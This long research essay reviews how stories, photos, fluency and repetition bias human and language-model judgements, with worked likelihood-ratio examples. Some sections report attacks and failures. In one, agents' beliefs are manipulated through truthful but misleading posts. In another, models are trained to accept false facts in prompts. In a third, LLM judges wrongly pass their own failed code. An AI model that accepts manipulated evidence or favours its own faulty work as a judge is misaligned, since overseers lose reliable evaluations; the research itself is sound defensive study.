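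After a bare verdict, guesses stayed 1.3 percentage points from 50% in the direction of the verdict. After a verdict with a story, they stayed 4.2 points away. To see how large that is, consider what a relevant verdict would have justified. If q is the share of positive ratings, and all values of q are equally likely, one positive verdict from a random analyst raises the best guess to

$$E[q\mid\text{positive}]=\frac{\int_0^1 q\cdot q\,dq}{\int_0^1 q\,dq}=\frac{1/3}{1/2}=\frac{2}{3}$$

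That is a rise of 16.7 points, so participants gave a story about the wrong company roughly a quarter of the influence that a relevant verdict deserved.

Confusion is an unlikely explanation. Everyone had passed a comprehension test, and in a separate experiment people learned that the information was irrelevant before they saw it. The story still shifted their guesses by 3.5 points, compared with 0.5 for the bare verdict. Participants were also more confident after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant verdict, though their guesses were less accurate. About a third of the story's extra effect came from people who denied that the story had influenced them.

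Vividness may not be the cause, however. The stories were generic praise or criticism, with no characters or events. When Musolff and colleagues replaced them with neutral descriptions, the extra effect of text fell from 2.4 points to 0.9, and the remaining 0.9 points were not statistically significant. Video left a larger extra effect than evaluative text, at 3.5 points, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A story's evaluative content seems to matter more than its length or medium, but this is tentative because the drop from 2.4 points to 0.9 is also small relative to the errors in the two estimates.

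Musolff and colleagues suggest that a story makes people imagine companies like the one described, which shifts their starting point before they weigh the verdict. When the verdict is later corrected, they discard it but keep the shifted starting point. A language model may not have this problem because its prompt still contains the original starting point, though the prompt also contains the story. The experiment would be easy to run on models, and any average shift away from 50% would be an error.

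### What one case is worth

The relevant verdict in that experiment was strong evidence because participants had almost no other information. A single case is much weaker evidence for someone who already knows how often such cases occur.

In the warehouse fire example, the figure of one in five might come from 200 investigated fires, 40 of which began in the wiring. A reader then finds a long article about one wiring fire, which describes the owner watching from across the street while thirty years of stock burned. If this was one of the 200 fires, the figure already includes it, so the article has a likelihood ratio of 1, however moving it is, and the rate stays at 40 in 200, or 20%.

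If the article describes another fire picked at random, it adds one observation and raises the reader's estimate from 40 in 200 to 41 in 201, or from 20% to 20.4%. But if the reader had known of only five fires, one of them caused by wiring, the same article would raise the estimate from 1 in 5 to 2 in 6, or from 20% to 33%. The value of an anecdote therefore depends on how much evidence the reader already had, as well as on the anecdote itself.

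Few stories reach readers at random. Suppose someone is unsure whether wiring causes 20% or 40% of fires. A randomly chosen fire is twice as likely to be a wiring fire under the higher rate, so finding that it is one has a likelihood ratio of 2. A reporter who searches a thousand fires for a wiring fire will almost certainly find one under either rate, so the article has a likelihood ratio of about 1. News stories, testimonials and viral posts often come from this kind of search. When they do, even a true case that the reader hasn't already counted provides little evidence of how common such cases are.

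One case can still show that something is possible. If a manufacturer claims that a new cable can't catch fire, a single confirmed fire refutes the claim, because the fire would have zero probability if the claim were true. A story can also reveal that the reader has been using the wrong base rate. If the burned warehouse had the same unusual fuse box as the reader's own, the reader should look for the rate of wiring fires in buildings with that fuse box, which the article can't supply.

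People do not always let stories override statistics. In *The narrative bias revisited*, Betsch, Haase and colleagues gave people a statistical base rate together with stories about single cases. The stories had the strongest effect on a non-numerical measure of risk, while two scales of subjective probability mainly followed the statistics. The non-numerical measure also better predicted what people intended to do. Testing a model only by asking it for a percentage could therefore miss an effect that would appear in its advice, such as whether it calls a treatment risky.

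When people do neglect base rates, vividness is only one possible reason. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank list the conjecture that people neglect base rates because they are pale and abstract compared with the details of a case, along with another, that people use a base rate to the extent that it seems causally relevant. Either could also explain a model's neglect of a base rate. An experimenter could distinguish between them by rewriting the case in duller words while keeping the base rate and the facts the same.

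### Models and the identifiable victim

Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, tested 16 language models for the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one named person than to a large group described by statistics. The study included ten experiments and 51,955 trials. Each model had a hypothetical $5 and could donate any whole number of dollars. One appeal gave a single victim's name, age and short life story, while the other described a food shortage affecting millions.

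In the basic experiment's 3,726 trials, models gave an average of $4.06 to the identified victim and $3.79 to the statistical ones, an effect size of d = 0.22. Raiyan compares this with a human average of about 0.10 for single victims. The human figure is disputed because a large replication with hypothetical donations found no effect.

Individual models also behaved in opposite ways, which the average hides. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave $4.36 to the identified victim and $3.18 to the others (d = 1.56). GPT-5.2 reversed the effect, giving $3.27 to the identified victim and $3.95 to the others, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a slight reversal too. Two models gave the full $5 every time. Newer models have since replaced several of these, and the spread makes it risky to predict how any particular successor would respond.

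Another experiment varied how the models reasoned before they chose an amount:

| Instruction | Identified victim | Statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Reason step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Reason about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Reason about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning widened the gap between what the models gave to an identified victim and to statistical victims from 17 cents to 42. Raiyan proposes that each sentence of the reasoning builds on the sympathy in the last one, but did not analyse the reasoning to check. Only the instruction to count lives per dollar removed the effect. The models could nearly always define the bias, but after reading an explanation of it they gave the same amount to the identified victim and 18 cents less to the statistical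 ones.

These results measure how models allocate help, not what they believe. A model that gives more to one child than to a famine appeal has not said anything false, and no likelihood ratio determines the right donation. The two appeals also differ in more than vividness. Five dollars might feed one child for some time but makes no visible difference to a shortage affecting millions, so a donor could prefer the child for a reason unrelated to the story's emotional force. Some other results are harder to defend, such as models donating $3.60 for one child and $3.59 for a group of eight when the appeals gave full personal details.

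These findings therefore support only limited conclusions about belief. Stories can clearly change what some models do, and prompting a model to reason doesn't always prevent this. But Geng and colleagues found that a model's stated position and its actions can shift by different amounts, so a change in donations doesn't show that the model revised any probability. Samanta and colleagues tested something closer to belief. They varied how a person told the story of a quarrel, and the models' final verdicts barely changed.

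Raiyan's experiment could be adapted to measure belief by telling a model that 40 of 200 fires started in the wiring, then asking for the chance that the next one will. Some runs would include the article about one of the 40 fires and others would not, but the correct answer is 20% in both cases. Running the test with and without step-by-step reasoning would show whether reasoning enlarges an error in the model's estimate or only changes how generous the model is.

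### Unsupported stories made of true parts

A story can also mislead when every statement in it is true. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) studied 1,090 rumours from six news events, including the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. For each rumour, models read a series of social media posts whose individual claims agreed with the source records. None of the posts presented the rumour as established fact, but together they suggested it. Each model wrote an interpretation of the posts and then judged whether they supported the rumour.

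Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one example, the posts placed a police officer at the scene when the attack began and later reported the officer's death. The model concluded that the officer was the first victim, though the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. In another, 13 people at a siege became 13 hostages.

The fragments in these examples have some value as evidence. An officer who was present from the start is somewhat more likely to have died first than one who arrived later. The error is to treat a modest increase in probability as proof. By the conjunction rule, the account with the added connection can't be more probable than the fragments alone, even if it makes a better story. The selection problem from the fire article also applies here. If someone picked the posts because they fit a rumour, their fit is weak evidence that the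 rumour is true.

The models were mostly small or old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku among the most capable, so the acceptance rates may not hold for current systems. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so the rates count unsupported conclusions, which were not always mistaken. The models also had to choose between true and false and could not answer that the posts were inconclusive. Acceptance also depended heavily on how the material was put together. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, it was 77% with the full procedure and 27% with a much simpler one.

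Additional review did not stop the models from accepting most of the rumours. When five copies of a model voted, the majority still accepted 60% to 75% of them, depending on the group of models. All five had read the same posts, so their agreement added almost no evidence. A separate judge model that saw both the posts and the five reports accepted 58% to 70%. Hu and colleagues also asked two small models to reason step by step, and both accepted more rumours than before, which resembles the pattern in the donation experiment.

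Measuring which posts move a model most also fails to identify the misleading ones. In six small models, deleting the most influential post reversed the acceptance of a rumour in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% for a random other post. But when Hu and colleagues built artificial cases in which the posts did establish the conclusion, the models' responses to individual posts varied in much the same way. Because good evidence and a misleading hint can have equally large effects, a check has to examine whether the posts support the conclusion.

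### Checking for direct support

Hu and colleagues built such a check. A separate model classifies each post by whether it would establish the claim if accurate or would only make it plausible. For example, posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers make it plausible that an airport has closed, while an official closure notice establishes it. If the posts strongly promote a claim but none establishes it, the system adds a warning to the prompt that no post directly supports the claim.

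Four models made more accurate decisions about 158 rumours and 80 true claims when they were given the warning and a new option to answer "uncertain". Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points when the posts used real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when Hu and colleagues replaced the names with fictional ones and generated new posts.

Part of this gain may come from accepting fewer claims overall. Rejecting or declining to accept a rumour counted as correct, and rumours made up two thirds of the test, so a model that accepted nothing would have scored 66%. With the check, the four models scored between 68% and 77% on the fictional versions and lower on the real ones. In signal detection terms, the check may have shifted the criterion more than it improved discriminability. The results also don't separate the effect of the warning from that of the "uncertain" option, which might have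 helped on its own.

On the versions with real names, the check found a directly supporting post for 39% of the true claims and 6% of the rumours. Finding such a post is therefore useful evidence for the claim, with a likelihood ratio of about 6. Not finding one has a ratio of about 0.65, so it should lower confidence only a little. A model that rejected every claim without direct support would reject most of the true ones.

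This happens partly because the check assesses each post separately. Two altitude readings taken a minute apart can show that an aircraft was falling fast, though neither can alone. Hu and colleagues propose extending the check to such combinations by linking each step of an inference to the posts that support it. This would also suit the warehouse case, where a reader may need both an alarm log and a wiring plan to locate a fault. Until the check is extended, "uncertain" is a better response to the warning than "false", particularly if it leads someone to look for the missing evidence.

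### False facts in narrative form

Narrative form may also make models more likely to act on a false statement. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained small models to treat any statement in a marked part of the prompt as true, which could help safety researchers study how a model behaves under a false belief. They note as a limitation that models act on false facts more when the facts have a narrative style.

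They give no figures for this, and the models had been trained to accept such facts, so the remark is weak evidence about ordinary models. A related experiment doesn't clearly support the remark. Sutradhar and Roger rewrote single-sentence facts as news articles and policy documents and counted how often a model used the fact without naming the prompt as its source. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 77% with single sentences to about 40% with documents, because the model cited the documents more often. After further training against citing the prompt, the rate was at least 69% in every format. But news articles and policy documents need not tell a story, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of narrative.

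## Pictures that prove nothing

Pictures allow a cleaner test than stories because an experimenter can put a photo beside a claim without changing its wording. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) found that photos can make people more inclined to believe a claim even when the photos provide no evidence for or against it. "Truthiness" is the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes from the gut rather than from books.

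### Dead or alive

In the first experiment, 92 students in New Zealand saw 80 celebrity names, half of them fairly obscure, and had three seconds to judge each one. Half of the students judged the claim "This famous person is alive", and the other half judged "This famous person is dead". Half of the names came with a photo of the person at work, such as a politician at a podium. The photos made students more inclined to answer "true" to both claims, mainly for the obscure names. A repeat with 48 Canadian students gave the same result.

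The two groups can't both have been updating correctly. A photo's likelihood ratio for "dead" is the reciprocal of its ratio for "alive", so a photo that multiplies the odds of one by 1.2 must divide the odds of the other by 1.2. If a photo of a living politician is slight evidence that the politician is still alive, it should have made "dead" less believable.

In another experiment, some students saw a short description taken from the photo instead of the photo itself, such as "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". The descriptions worked about as well as the photos, so a language model that can't process images could receive the same cue. A final experiment used trivia, including the claim about macadamia nuts and peaches, and the effect again appeared mainly on difficult claims. Across the four experiments, the added photo or description accounted for 5% to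 19% of the variation in bias that the other factors left unexplained.

Later work suggests a small effect. In *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, King-Nyberg (2025) estimates a typical Cohen's d of about 0.20 and warns that even this may be too high because of unpublished null results. In the last of her six preregistered experiments, people who judged claims and photos together accepted 58% of the claims with a photo and 54% of those without. One of the six experiments found no significant effect. Pulm, Gast and Rummel (2024) also found none among 98 people in *A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words*. But King-Nyberg calculates that a standard experiment needs about 255 people for a 90% chance of detecting the effect, so their null result is only weak evidence against it.

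The effect also varies from claim to claim, and a photo made some of King-Nyberg's claims seem less true. A test with only a few claims could therefore give almost any result. But the effect can last. In *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013), people judged the same claims again 48 hours later without photos, and the earlier photos still affected their judgments.

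Pictures seem to matter less when the text is informative. In *Pictures Are Not Always Worth a Thousand Words*, Whitehead, Davis and colleagues (2025) corrected common misconceptions, such as the belief that encephalitis is an inflammation of the liver. The written corrections worked well, and adding a picture of the liver or the brain made no difference in any of six experiments.

### When photos lower belief

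In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (2015), Newman, Garry and colleagues found that the effect depends on what else people see. When the same person saw some claims with a related photo and some without, the photos made people more willing to answer "true", shifting the response criterion by about 0.16. A shift of that size would raise someone's acceptance rate from 50% to about 56%. The photos had no consistent effect on how well people told true claims from false ones (d′).

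In two later experiments, with 301 people each, each person saw only claims with related photos, only claims with unrelated photos, or only claims without photos. The effect of related photos disappeared, with an estimate of −0.02 and a margin of error of about 0.09. Unrelated photos, such as a lizard beside a claim about thermometers, lowered belief when people compared them with claims that had no photo, but had no effect when related photos were also included.

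Testing a model with and without the picture in separate conversations stops it from making its two answers agree, but also removes the contrast that the effect in people seems to depend on. A model that passes such a test might still favour the illustrated items in a news feed where only some items have pictures, so a thorough test would also include mixed lists.

Psychologists have offered several explanations. People may trust photos because photos so often record real events. They may search a photo for pseudo-evidence, meaning details that seem to support the claim but don't. One person who saw the macadamia photo accepted the claim because the nuts "kind of look like peaches". Or a photo may make a claim easier to process, and people may mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Written descriptions also work, which is evidence against trust in photos being the main cause. The effect needs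 a contrast, which fits the ease explanation because people notice ease mostly when it changes.

Zhang, Newman and Schwarz, in *When photos backfire* (2021), found a way to separate ease from pseudo-evidence. In two experiments, 1,200 people judged claims such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than Roses". Readers tend to think first about the item named first, so a photo of shrimp should make this claim easier to process and a photo of roses should get in the way. If people treat any related photo as evidence, both photos should raise belief. The first experiment produced these shares of "true" answers:

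| Commodities | Photo of the first-named item | No photo | Photo of the second-named item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to picture | 61.5% | 52.6% | 49.7% |
| Easy to picture | 54.0% | 53.6% | 45.8% |

A photo of the first item raised belief when the items were obscure, and a photo of the second item lowered belief when the items were familiar. The second experiment showed the same pattern with smaller effects. If people were treating the photos as evidence, it would be hard to explain why a related photo lowered belief.

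A photo may make the pictured item seem more important, and so more likely to rise in price. Zhang and colleagues reply that this wouldn't explain why familiarity mattered. The reply is reasonable, but the evidence on familiarity is weaker than the evidence for the main result. Each experiment alone confirmed only half of the pattern, and both halves were clear only in the combined data.

### Images and resharing

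*Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (Plebe, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tests for a similar effect in four models that take both images and text. The researchers collected 500 political news items, half true and half false, with their accompanying images from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A model read an item with or without its image and rated how likely a social media user would be to reshare it. The researchers varied the user's personality, politics and other traits, and had each model answer ten times per version.

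Adding an image raised the models' resharing rate by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news, in relative terms. In absolute terms, images raised the overall rate by about 7 percentage points, and the increase was about 2.5 points larger for false news than for true news. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-VL had the largest relative increases on false news, at 20.1% and 21.2%, while the effect of images on Claude 3 Haiku didn't differ significantly between false and true news. A blank image made no significant difference, so the effect came from what the pictures showed.

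The larger rise for false news doesn't prove that images made the models worse at telling true news from false. In the invented table of fire claims, photos also raised acceptance more for false claims than for true ones, even though d′ stayed the same.

Resharing is also different from believing. People reshare posts that amuse or anger them, and a model may be right to predict that they will share more posts with pictures. The images came from the original news items, so they weren't reliably non-probative. Some may have contained real or forged evidence, unlike the summer photo of the warehouse. The prompt also told the models to look for elements in the image that supported the message, which encourages the error under study. The experiment shows that images changed the sharing decisions these models attributed to users, but it is weak evidence about the models' beliefs. All four models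 are also old.

### Destabilised without being persuaded

*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing judgement itself. Its stress test, MIST, contains 200 sentences, each with a phrase that can be figurative or literal. "Hit the sack", for example, can mean going to bed or striking a bag. A judge labels the phrase on a four-step scale from fully figurative to fully literal. An aligned image shows the sense the sentence uses, and a misleading image shows the opposite. The instructions tell the judge to decide from the sentence alone, so neither image should change the label.

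Thirteen vision-language models labelled every sentence without an image, with an aligned image and with a misleading one. The aligned image changed 20.5% of the labels, and the misleading one changed 19.4%. As a control, the researchers left the image in place and deleted the instruction to ignore it, which changed 11.6%. Many of the label changes may therefore be a response to any change in the input. For GPT-5.2, one of the better judges, the three figures were 10.0%, 9.1% and 7.7%, so adding an image changed only slightly more labels than editing the prompt.

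The judges' labels leaned slightly away from the senses the images showed. If the images had persuaded the judges, a picture of someone striking a bag would have moved "hit the sack" towards the literal end of the scale. The two images led to different labels in 17.1% of cases, but only 37% of those differences went towards the sense shown. That share would have been about 50% if the content of the images had played no part. The judges may have overcorrected, which would be a mild form of penalising. The net drift was only four or five labels in a hundred, far fewer than the number that changed when an image appeared.

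Agreement with human annotators stayed almost the same, at 54.4% with no image, 53.7% with an aligned image and 54.7% with a misleading one. But the images changed which sentences the judges got right, and a developer who measured only overall accuracy would have missed this.

A picture persuades a judge if it shifts the judge's answers in a consistent direction. If the answers move both ways, with no connection to what the picture shows, it has destabilised the judge, and the average shift can be close to zero.

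These two faults need different remedies. Persuasion shifts a model's answers in one direction, so a developer can measure the average shift and correct for it, for instance by requiring more evidence before the model accepts an illustrated claim. An unstable judge has no average shift to correct, but averaging its answers over several irrelevant pictures should help, since shifts in opposite directions tend to cancel. Averaging won't correct persuasion, because all the pictures shift the answers the same way. Removing the picture fixes both faults, provided someone already knows that it is irrelevant.

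Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal either fault. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), distracting content in images lowered accuracy without making the written reasoning longer, and only a quarter of the reasoning mentioned it. Distracting text lengthened the reasoning because the models restated and kept returning to it. Advice to reason past distractions might therefore work better for text than for pictures.

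MIST has important gaps. Both images relate to the phrase, so the test has no wholly irrelevant picture. The judges ran with their reasoning modes off, and nobody measured how often people change their own labels on a second look. Labelling an idiom is also different from judging whether a claim is true.

In other tasks, the effect has depended on the picture's content. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), irrelevant negative images tended to make models less likely to choose the moral action, but by only about 1% at most. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) had models rate how concrete words are and how easily they can be pictured. Real images often improved the ratings of concrete words but frequently worsened those of abstract words, for which a picture is least likely to be relevant. The right remedy may differ from task to task.

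### When the photo's existence is evidence

Some photos show nothing relevant but are still evidence, because they would be hard to obtain if the claim were false. Suppose a stranger says they serviced a warehouse's wiring a month before it burned down and found the wiring dangerous. They attach a photo of a closed metal cabinet in the building's locked electrical room, with no fault visible. Suppose also that 50 in 100 people who had serviced the wiring would produce such a photo, compared with 2 in 100 who had made the story up. The photo then has a likelihood ratio of 25 for the claim that the stranger did the work. It supports the claim that the wiring was dangerous only indirectly, by giving a reader more reason to trust the stranger.

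By the same figures, the lack of a photo would also be evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 50/98, or about 0.5, so a reader should roughly halve the odds that a stranger without a photo did the work.

How much the cabinet photo proves depends on how easily an impostor could get one. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) found that pictures generated by GPT-Image-2 for false claims, including news pages and official documents, received consistently high credibility ratings. If 40 in 100 impostors could generate a convincing cabinet, the photo's ratio would fall from 25 to 1.25. An impostor might not even need a generator, since a real photo of another cabinet could work. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) notes that images taken out of context are now the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle. A model also has to check the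 photo itself and not rely on the caption. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) found that misleading text can override what a model sees in an image.

An experimenter could test whether a model accounts for all this by keeping the claim and the photo the same and changing only who has access. In one version the electrical room is locked, and in the other the cabinet stands on a public street. The photo should raise the model's probability for the claim much more in the first version. A model that ignores all pictures would not raise its probability in either version, and a model persuaded by any picture would raise it equally in both.

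## Fluency, repetition and familiar phrasing

Clear print, simple wording or repetition can make a claim easier to process, as a photo may. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* defines processing fluency as the subjective experience of ease or effort in mental work such as perceiving, recalling or deciding. Fluency can be perceptual, as when print is easy to read, or conceptual, as when a reader grasps the meaning at once. According to Schwarz (2023), people are more likely to accept a statement that is easy to process, even when the ease comes from something incidental to it.

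### Why repeated claims seem truer

People tend to rate a claim as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes the original 1977 experiment, in which college students rated statements in three sessions two weeks apart. The students gave repeated statements higher ratings than statements that appeared only once, whether the statements were true or false. Repetition therefore seems to have made the students more willing to accept statements as true without helping them tell true from false. Later experiments found the effect for fake news after a single earlier exposure, and even for claims that contradicted what people already knew.

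*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled the experiments on trivia and put the effect at roughly 0.4 standard deviations when comparing ratings of the same statement at its first and second appearance, and 0.5 when comparing repeated statements with new ones. An effect of 0.5 means that the average repeated statement gets a higher rating than about 69% of new ones, and it is more than twice King-Nyberg's estimate for photos. Both figures may be somewhat too high, since concern about publication bias was one reason for a newer meta-analysis. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants.

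Fluency is the usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people read statements in black or yellow ink on a white background. They judged the black statements, which were easier to read, true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and judged the yellow ones true at chance level. But *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* notes that varying visual contrast has given mixed results, while the effect of repetition is very robust. Repetition may therefore also work in other ways, for example because people recognise the statement or because it fits with other things they remember.

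People also seem to learn from experience what ease of processing means. In one experiment, people first learned that easily read statements were usually false and hard-to-read ones usually true, then applied this lesson to statements that were easy to process for a different reason. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can also make information seem more fake, whereas it should do the opposite if ease simply made people more favourable towards a claim. Both results suggest that people use fluency as a learned cue. Fluency still has some influence when better information is available. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2018), in *Experiential fluency and declarative advice jointly inform judgments of truth*, found that people combined it with explicit advice.

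### When ease is a sign of truth

Fluency may be a good cue to truth, even though it is learned. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that people are justified in using fluency if most of the statements they meet are true. They count a belief as justified when a reliable process produced it. Repetition makes a statement fluent, and true statements recur more often than false ones, so a person who trusts fluent statements will be right more often than one who ignores fluency.

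True statements can recur more often than false ones because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If seven of ten people say the capital of Australia is Canberra and the other three say Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, a listener hears the true claim seven times and each false claim once. People also rate correct sums as easier to read than incorrect ones, so truth may make a statement fluent even without repetition. But that ease depends on what the person believes, so someone who has learned a falsehood will probably find it fluent too.

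Stated exactly, fluency supports a claim only if

$$\frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{false})}>1$$

Familiarity isn't necessarily evidence of truth, even if most statements in circulation are true. If a reader has already met 30% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones, familiarity has a likelihood ratio of 1, whatever the proportion of true statements. Familiarity favors truth only if a given true statement is more likely to be repeated than a given false one, and people who repeat falsehoods on purpose can prevent that.

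The following invented figures show how. A reader judges 1,000 claims, of which 700 are true, and treats the ones they have seen before as fluent. In the second column, a campaign has spread most of the false claims widely:

| | Ordinary conditions | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| True claims the reader has seen before | 420 of 700 | 420 of 700 |
| False claims the reader has seen before | 90 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
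| Likelihood ratio of familiarity | 2 | 0.67 |
| Chance that a familiar claim is true | 82% | 61% |
| Chance that an unfamiliar claim is true | 57% | 90% |

After the campaign, 70% of the claims are still true, but only 61% of the familiar ones are, so familiarity has become evidence against a claim. A reader who trusts familiar claims as much as before will be 82% confident in them and wrong about 39% of them.

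Reber and Unkelbach's argument also applies best to someone who doesn't know why a claim feels familiar. If a reader knows that a claim is easy to process because it is printed in black ink, or because an experimenter showed it to them last week, that ease gives them no further evidence that the claim is true.

The same is true of repetition that a reader can trace to its source. In the warehouse case, the neighbour's report had a likelihood ratio of 3, which raised the probability of a wiring fire to 0.43. If a second, equally reliable neighbour independently reports the flickering, the ratios multiply to 9 and the probability rises to 0.69. If the second message is only a copy of the first, the probability should stay at 0.43. A person may forget where they heard something and remember only that it sounds familiar. A language model usually has both messages in its prompt, so it can check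 whether they come from the same neighbour.

### Perplexity as a stand-in for fluency

Language models may have no feeling of ease, so researchers use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) is the probability the model assigned to token i given all the tokens before it. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the tokens of a three-token answer, the average of the negative logarithms is 2 ln 2 and the perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

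Perplexity resembles fluency in some ways. It is lower for phrases that were common in a model's training text, and it usually falls when a sentence is repeated in the same prompt, since models are good at predicting repeated text. But low perplexity doesn't mean less computation, because a standard language model does the same amount for a predictable token as for a surprising one. Human fluency also depends partly on contrast with whatever else a person is reading. The formula for perplexity doesn't show whether a model detects its own perplexity and uses it as a cue, so answering that takes an experiment.

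Perplexity reflects content as well as wording. A model that has learned geography will assign "Canberra" a higher probability than "Sydney" after a question about Australia's capital, so a judge model may favor the lower-perplexity answer because it is correct. The judge is biased toward familiar wording only if it still favors that wording when both answers contain the same information.

Style can also distort perplexity as a measure of familiarity. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found that placing a ready-made answer directly after a question can produce a high perplexity only because the model would have phrased the answer differently. They collected the model's natural reply, had GPT-4.1 insert the answer into a reply of that style, and computed the perplexity of the inserted words alone. This method measures familiarity with the content better, but it removes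 much of what a researcher studying the effect of wording would want to keep.

### Do judges prefer familiar text?

Much of the interest in perplexity comes from research on self-preference, the tendency of an LLM judge to favour its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) proposed that this happens because judges favour text with low perplexity, and a model's own answers have low perplexity for that model. The study used a public collection of 33,000 conversations, each with two models' answers and a human verdict on which was better.

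GPT-4 showed the largest self-preference of the eight judges. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The study uses this difference, 0.52, as its measure of bias. The measure may overstate the problem. A judge that had learned to associate GPT-4's style with good answers would also show a gap, and the association would usually be correct here, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs.

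Wataoka and colleagues could measure perplexity for six judges, and they compared those judges' choices with people's at each level of difference in perplexity between the answers. Most judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, four of them more strongly than people did. In four of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than authorship. Newer Llama models also responded to perplexity more than people did. But perplexity was not available for GPT-4, so the researchers couldn't test whether it explains the largest bias they found. They also didn't rewrite answers to change their perplexity, so some other feature of predictable text may have caused the preference. Wan and colleagues, who also relied on correlations, had found only a small and inconsistent link between perplexity and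 persuasiveness.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the explanation on tasks with known answers. Twelve language-model judges decided whether a response met specific requirements, such as containing no commas or passing a code test, and a program supplied the correct verdict. The researchers divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own failed responses by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They also used medical conversations, where a majority vote of five judges stood in for the correct verdict.

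If perplexity explained self-preference, the ratio should fall to 1 when judges compare texts equally familiar to them. Pombal and colleagues tested this on nine judges, using only the quarter of responses with the lowest perplexity for each judge. The ratio was 0.94 for simple instructions, 1.03 for medical conversations and 1.48 for code. Perplexity could therefore account for self-preference on the instructions, where most judges showed little of it anyway, but not on code. Whether a judge recognised a response as its own made more difference. On code, the ratio was 1.88 when a judge recognised its own response and 0.72 when it did not.

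Familiarity and favouritism may not fully explain why models pass their own faulty work. A model that misunderstands a programming problem can write a faulty program and later pass it because it still misunderstands the problem. This might help explain an extreme result for GPT-5, which wrongly passed 38% of its own failed code tests but only about 2% of other models' failures. GPT-5's mistakes were also harder to spot, but in three of the four difficulty groups Pombal and colleagues checked, it still wrongly passed its own failures at 7 to 15 times the rate for other models' failures. In the easiest group, it wrongly passed none of its own.

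Preferences between languages are also hard to explain by perplexity alone. Zhou and colleagues had seven judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to questions professionally translated into 14 languages. The researchers told the judges to disregard language. When the question was in English, most judges tended to prefer the English answer, whether or not it was correct. When the question was in the other language, the preference varied by judge.

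In the comparisons that Zhou and colleagues plotted for M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained for multilingual use, the correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for only 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more inclined to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Adding language to the statistical model improved its predictions most for less widely used languages such as Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their perplexity measurements were noisy. This noise would make perplexity look less important than it is and language more important. Models also tend to split words from rarer languages into more tokens, so equal perplexity per token may not mean equal familiarity.

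Matched pairs would test the explanation more directly. An experimenter could write the same claim in common and in unusual words, confirm that people understand both versions the same way, and measure how the model's log-odds change. If this change correlated with the difference in perplexity across many claims and wordings, familiar phrasing would be a more likely cause than authorship or language.

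### Repetition within a prompt

Bouleimen and colleagues tested four models by repeating claims without changing their wording. Each model played a social media user who read five feeds of four posts and could comment on a post, reshare it or do nothing. One post appeared in all five feeds. The model then rated that post's claim and three claims it had not seen from 1 to 7. The experiment covered 100 claims and produced 336,000 ratings.

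To find out whether any boost was specific to truth, the researchers also collected ratings of importance, interest and sentiment. In people, familiarity can make things more likeable in general, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. The average changes after repetition were:

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
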